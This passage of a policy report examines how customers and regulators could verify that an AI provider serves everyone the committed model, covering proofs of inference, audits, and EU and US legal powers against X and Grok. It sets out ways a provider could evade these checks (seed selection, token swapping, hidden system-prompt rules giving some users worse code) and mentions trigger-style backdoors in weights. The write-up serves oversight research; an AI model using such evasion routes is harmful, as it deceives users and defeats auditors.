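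Both systems also require the model to run in whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding errors would break an exact proof. Solberg's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model ranked a different next token as most likely than the original did at 13.7 percent of positions, and its score on a test of academic knowledge fell from 83.2 to 81.8 percent. A provider would have to serve this version to everybody. If only customers who asked for proofs got it, the proofs would not show which model the others got. Song's design doesn't need a whole-number version because it allows small rounding errors at each step.

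Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable isn't suitable for closed models yet. FlashProve hides the weights, and its team used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol's main guarantees. But Pogorelec says the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

### Proving the result of an audit

A provider could also prove that the committed model passed an audit. It would prove that the model produced each answer to the test questions, then prove that a fixed scoring program produces the stated result from those answers. For the first section's test, proving the 4,000 answers about code security would take about ten hours on one chip at FlashProve's speed if each request and answer together totaled 1,024 tokens. Proving that the security scanner ran correctly would take additional time.

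The provider must commit to the weights before it learns the evaluation questions, or it could train a model to pass. It must also use the same commitment when it serves customers. Pogorelec notes that evaluators currently can't confirm the model they tested is the one being served. With proofs tied to one commitment, customers could confirm this themselves.

Running the audit inside a TEE would take much less computation. The protected area loads the committed weights and the auditor's questions, runs the test, and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights and questions. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the provider. But the provider shouldn't own the machine, because of the physical attacks described earlier. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organization FAR.AI, suggests enclosures that prevent or record tampering.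 It adds that current systems typically can't handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

### Same function, different treatment

Proofs like these establish that everyone's answers come from the same function F. Write each answer as

y = F(x, c, r),

where x is the user's request, c is everything else the model reads and r is the seed. Ana and Ben can both have valid proofs for the same F and still get different treatment, because the provider may supply a different c for each of them.

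For example, the committed system prompt could have a blank for the user's country, followed by a rule to skip security checks if the country is Brazil. The provider fills in the blank truthfully for each user, and every answer matches the commitment. If the proof hides the prompt, users can't see the rule.

An audit therefore has to account for every input that can differ between users:

| Input | What the provider would have to do |
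|---|---|
| System prompt | Commit to the full template and list every blank in it |
| Account details and location | Leave them out, or show users exactly what it filled in |
| Stored memory | Turn it off, or show users the exact text |
| Search results and other tool output | Record them and commit to the software that fetched them |
| Router and output filters | Commit to their rules, and prove that it followed them |
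| Seed | Use a number that it can't choose after seeing the request |

Song's first version doesn't cover separate classifiers, which would need their own commitments, and it can't establish whether information from outside tools is true. So a service could give Ana worse search results than Ben and still prove that the model handled those results correctly.

A provider that picks the seed can choose among the committed model's possible answers. Suppose the model writes a clean function half the time. The provider can keep generating answers for Ana until one has a flaw, which takes two tries on average. It can then send her that answer with a valid proof, because the committed model did write it. Song explicitly leaves this kind of manipulation out of scope. Solberg derives the seed from a number supplied by the customer, so the provider can't choose it.

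If the provider lists all the blanks, auditing becomes much easier. To test whether a user's country matters, an auditor no longer needs accounts, phone numbers and payment cards in Brazil. With the provider's permission, the auditor can run an ordinary matched-pair probe on the committed function by filling the blank with "Brazil" and then "Germany", keeping the seed the same, and comparing the answers.

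The probe can still detect only behavior that the auditor's questions trigger. The committed weights may contain a trigger that responds to something in the request itself, which the provider can't leave out of the model's input.

### Checking some answers or all of them

Proving every answer at FlashProve's cost would take at least 72 times the chip time of serving the model. A provider could prove a random share instead. If it alters m answers and the checker demands proofs for a share q of all answers, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is

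1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

The table assumes that each proof covers the whole answer.

| Share of answers proved | Extra chip time, compared with serving | Chance of catching 10 altered answers | Chance of catching 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 times | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 7.2 times | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 72 times | 100% | 100% |

Random checks work well against a company that gives a whole country worse code, but much less well against one that alters ten answers for a single journalist. A checker with a trusted copy of the model can examine far more answers, because recomputing all of them would take perhaps a fifth to a third as much compute as generating them.

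Some systems save time by checking only random parts of each answer's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system's full proof of a similar model. In exchange, the method has to assume that different models produce distinguishable internal results.

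Song's system also samples, and its default settings suit customers worried about being served a cheaper substitute. They are designed to catch a provider that gets at least half of the work wrong. Each sample has at most a one-in-two chance of missing such a provider, so the probability that 105 samples all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider privately retries 2⁶⁴ times to find samples that miss its errors, its chance of escaping detection is only about 2⁻⁴¹.

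Ana's problem could lie in one token out of a thousand. If the provider ran the committed model honestly but then swapped that token, 105 random checks of token choices would catch the swap only about 10 percent of the time, and the provider could retry until the checks missed it. Song accepts this gap. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. A stricter setting lowers the limit to 10 percent of tokens but takes about 6.6 times as much proving work, and it still leaves plenty of room for a security flaw.

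Customers could make better use of a limited number of full proofs by choosing which answers to have proved. The provider would commit to each answer's inputs and seed when it sends the answer, and keep the records for a few weeks. If Ana later found a flaw in her database function, she could request a proof for that answer. The provider couldn't know in advance which answers she would pick, and it couldn't produce a valid proof for one it had altered. It might blame a technical fault. But Song's target is for an honest service to fail less than once in a million answers, so repeated failures for the same customer would be strong evidence against the provider.

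## Legal powers to look inside: the European Commission, X and Grok

A provider can decline to publish a commitment or prove its answers, but a regulator can order it to hand over records and explain them, and fine it if it refuses. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has used such powers on Elon Musk's social network X since 2023. In January 2026 it also began investigating Grok, the AI chatbot built into X.

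In both cases, the Commission has had to investigate software that outsiders can't see. An audit for hidden user-conditional behavior would need the same kinds of evidence, although neither case concerns a chatbot that secretly treats some users worse.

### What the Commission got from X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, and reduce them. These duties have applied to X since August 28, 2023.

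The European Commission sent X a formal request for information that October and opened proceedings on December 18. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes six such requests in all, along with interviews and the Commission's own tests of the site.

Part of the case was about blue checkmarks. Twitter once gave them to prominent accounts whose identity it had confirmed, but under Musk people can buy them. In a January 2024 interview, a former Twitter employee confirmed to the Commission that staff had warned decision-makers in writing, before the change, that it could confuse users and help impersonators. When the Commission asked what experiments the company had run, X replied that it had done no research or A/B testing on how users understood the new checkmarks. A mystery shopper who bought a checkmark couldn't have learned about the warning or that X hadn't run any experiments.

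The Commission also objected to a rule that treats accounts differently. X ranks paying subscribers' replies higher, with a bigger boost for more expensive plans, and doesn't tell readers about the boost. The Commission didn't need special powers to find this rule, because X describes it on a help page.

In January 2025, the Commission asked for evidence about X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*, the Commission gave X until February 15 to hand over internal documents about the system and recent changes to it, and ordered X to keep documents about future changes for the rest of the year. The Commission also demanded access to some of X's APIs for "direct fact-finding on content moderation and virality of accounts", according to Engadget's *The EU wants to know just how X’s recommendation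 algorithm works* (2025).

The documents describe the rules, and the API data can show whether posts spread as the documents imply. The order to keep records makes it riskier for X to delete evidence of a change.

### The fine, the appeal and the Grok investigation

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million. Of this, €45 million was for the checkmarks, €35 million for an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and €40 million for obstructing researchers. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) write in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that X's failures included an overly strict reading of who counts as a researcher, poor handling of applications and tight limits on data.

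X and Musk are challenging the fine, the first imposed under the DSA, in the EU's second-highest court. BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department applied to join the case on their side.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access, although the board of national regulators that advises the Commission had found the plan inadequate overall. X has six months to carry out the plan under closer supervision, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026).

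The Grok case began after X users got the chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. On January 26, 2026, the Commission began examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the Commission also extended the recommender case to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok.

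*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called for firm enforcement on December 3, 2026, when the Grok case was still undecided. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok, so a regulator who relied on those reports would not have known to ask about it.

### The EU's legal tools

The Commission can also use the AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of tasks). The table lists the main provisions in the two laws that an auditor looking for hidden conditions would want to use.

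| Provision | Who can use it | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(1) and (3) | The Commission, and the regulator in the platform's EU home country | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work and how the company tests them |
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Researchers approved by that regulator | Internal data for studying systemic risks in the EU |
| DSA, Article 69 | The Commission | Entry to offices, copies of records, and explanations of IT systems, algorithms and data handling |
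| DSA, Article 72 | The Commission | Access to databases and algorithms, orders to keep documents, and help from outside experts |
| AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission | A general-purpose model's documentation, and other information needed to check compliance |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Access to evaluate a general-purpose model through an API or other means, including source code |

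The Commission has had its inspection and monitoring powers under the DSA since November 2022. It can use them only to enforce the DSA, but the DSA requires platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and this gives the Commission a ground to check whether a model treats some users worse. The affected users must be in the EU, so the Commission might be able to act if a model wrote worse code for Brazilians living in Portugal, but not if it did so only for customers in Brazil.

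Outside researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 29, 2025, when detailed rules the Commission adopted in July took effect. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. For X, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision. X then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

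The DSA covers few AI services. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* listed 19 platforms in July 2025, and none was a stand-alone chatbot. The law covers Grok through X, though Grok's status there is arguable. Vergnolle notes that Grok has three variants and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system whose risks X had to assess. A coding model that programmers use through an API would normally fall outside the DSA.

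The AI Act does cover such models. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. The AI Office may evaluate a model to judge compliance if the company's documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. A company that refuses access or gives false information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

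However, the duties for general-purpose models mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, severe risks. None requires a company to give all its customers equally good code. Article 92 covers the model, but many of the places where a condition can enter, such as the router and the system prompt, are in the service around it. Article 75 lets the AI Office supervise that service if the same company made both.

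In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the AI Office the sole supervisor in most such cases and extending its role to AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. This would put Grok's model and its integration into X under one regulator. The best-known recent addition to the AI Act, which is narrower, bans AI tools that undress people in pictures. Vergnolle writes that it took effect in the first week of December 2026.

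### The United States: testing before release

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public knows little about what the tests cover.

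Even a thorough test before release would reveal little about how a company later treats each account. The testers use their own accounts, before ordinary customers have any history with the model. After release, the company can change a router rule or system prompt within minutes, without altering the weights that the government tested. Some conditions can't arise until customers start using the service. OpenAI, for example, rerouted Codex accounts only after its monitor had repeatedly flagged their requests.

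Consumer protection law applies after release. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a company sold access to one model but secretly gave some accounts a cheaper one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

A hidden instruction to write worse code is harder to fit into this definition, because the customer does get the advertised model. The FTC could argue that the company misled customers by leaving out an important fact. It could also call the practice unfair, but it would have to show that the practice caused substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh. The company could defend itself by citing a clause in its terms that lets it vary the service.

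The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can order companies to describe their practices even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies, including xAI, about their consumer chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It could ask the same companies which account details affect their models' answers.

### Inspecting a claim about nationality

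Suppose a company that sells a coding assistant claims that in March, none of its rules made answers depend on a user's nationality. The company may not even record nationality, unless it has checked someone's passport. The claim could therefore be literally true while a rule picks out people with Brazilian phone numbers. The inspector should first get the company to extend the claim to anything that stands in for nationality, and then ask for these records:

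| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| A list of all the data held about users | Nationality and stand-ins for it, such as phone prefix, card country and language |
| Router rules, feature flags and their history | Any rule that used one of these fields in March |
| System prompt templates | Blanks that the server fills from these fields |
| A register of experiments | Trials limited to certain countries, and the accounts in them |
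| Request logs | The exact input, model, settings and filters behind each answer |
| Internal messages and approvals | Who asked for each rule, and why |

Searching the code for the word "nationality" can miss rules that depend on it. For example, a rule might apply to "group 7", a list of accounts that someone drew up elsewhere using passport data. The inspector therefore has to find out how the company made each list.

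The logs then show how the service treated people. Suppose 4 percent of Brazilians' requests went to a weaker model, but only 1 percent of Germans' requests did. Splitting the requests by subscription plan might explain this:

| | Share of requests on free plan | Sent to weaker model on free plan | Sent to weaker model on paid plan | Sent to weaker model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilians | 80% | 5% | 0% | 4% |
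| Germans | 20% | 5% | 0% | 1% |

The service treats both groups alike within each plan, so differences in plan explain the whole gap. Outside testers would struggle to show this because they don't know which plans other customers have. An inspector can also count every request instead of sampling, and could list every organization affected by a safeguard as rare as the one in Fable 5.

All of this assumes that the logs are accurate. To check, the inspector takes a complete copy of them before asking Brazilian customers for answers they saved in March, so the company can't know in advance which records will be checked. If it deleted or changed 1 percent of the Brazilians' records, comparing 300 randomly chosen saved answers with the logs would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one mismatch. The chance is much lower if the company altered the records of only a few people, who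 may not be among the volunteers.

A saved answer can match the log even if the settings in the log are wrong. The inspector can test for this by rerunning the volunteers' requests with the logged input and settings. Suppose a security scanner finds flaws in 60 percent of 400 answers that Brazilians received, but in 50 percent of a very large number of reruns. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the gap is four standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Something missing from the logs probably made the original answers worse.

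If the logs include stored memory, the reruns also rule it out as the cause of the gap, because each rerun uses the same memory as the original. But if the model responds to a mention of Brazil in the memory or prompt, the reruns will be as bad as the originals, so the inspector also needs matched-pair probes that change that detail. A trigger in the weights could still go unnoticed if none of the logged requests activates it.

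The company may also have deleted the logs under its privacy rules, or never kept them for certain business customers. An inspector who wants to examine records from March should ideally order the company to keep them before March begins.

### What legal powers can't guarantee

Regulators still depend heavily on what a company gives them. When the Commission asked for the worldwide turnover of all the businesses Musk controls, X supplied the figure for only one part of the group, so the Commission had to set the fine without the full figure. Under the DSA, a company that gives incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its annual income or turnover, but someone has to notice the problem first, which may take help from an insider, as it did at Volkswagen.

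Investigations are also slow, and an AI company could change its routing rules hundreds of times during one. The Commission took almost two years to reach its decision on X, and it opened a case against Meta in April 2024 but reached only preliminary findings on scam advertisements on December 3, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

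Few people can read a large AI company's serving software, and the regulator has to compete with AI companies to hire them. The biggest platforms pay a fee toward their own supervision, but the DSA caps it at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income, so a company that makes no profit pays nothing.

The public may not learn what the inspectors saw. EU officials have to protect business secrets, and even X's outside advisers had only five working days in a Commission data room to read the full case file. The Commission marked its decision "SENSITIVE" and restricted it to people with a need to know, but a copy appeared on the website of the US House Judiciary Committee in January 2026, with some details of X's ownership and finances blacked out. Customers will often have to trust a regulator's word that a company has no hidden rule, much as they would otherwise have to trust the company.

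Borders limit inspections too. The Commission addressed its decision to three companies and Musk, but only one of the four has an address in the EU, in Dublin. The Commission can demand documents from the others, but its inspectors can't enter an office in California without American consent. The Justice Department's support for X suggests that consent would be hard to get.

### How much access should auditors have?

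In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to examine a model's internal workings, documentation, training data and deployment details. Otherwise, they can miss problems that ordinary questions don't reveal, and can't explain the ones they find. For example, a hidden user-conditional rule that triggers too rarely for outside tests to find could be obvious from one line of a router's settings.

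Companies have good reasons to resist outside inspection. Every extra copy of the weights is another chance for someone to steal them. Request logs contain customers' private conversations and confidential code. Disclosing the exact rules for catching fraud or dangerous requests would also help people evade them, as Anthropic argued about visible classifiers. Even with access, an audit may not be critical. Large platforms choose and pay the auditors who check their DSA compliance every year, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

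Most of these objections are weaker for the records in the nationality example. An inspector can read router rules and system prompts on the company's premises without taking a copy, and can check the logs with software that reports only totals. Approved auditors with a legal duty of secrecy could do this without holding the weights. The case for also handing over the weights depends on whether there is reason to suspect they contain a trigger.

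### When a government wants the condition

All of these powers belong to governments, and a government may itself have asked for the hidden condition. Some conditions that governments ask for are lawful and public. Under US export rules, for example, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so a company may have to check its users' nationality before giving them access.

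Other orders are secret. In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted cloud backups, under a law that forbids companies to reveal such orders. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from users in the UK, who could see that the option had gone. If a government ordered an AI company to give certain users less accurate answers or less secure code, those users might notice nothing unusual.

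An inspector from the government that ordered the rule might be told to ignore it. An inspector from another country might find the rule in the code but be unable to learn who ordered it. The company could be fined in one country for hiding the order and prosecuted in another for revealing it. To make such an order harder to hide, the company could let regulators from several countries inspect the same records. It could also regularly publish a statement that it has received no secret orders to treat users differently, and stop if one arrives. That would warn customers, though they wouldn't know which users or answers the order affected. Some governments might also forbid the company to stop publishing the statement.
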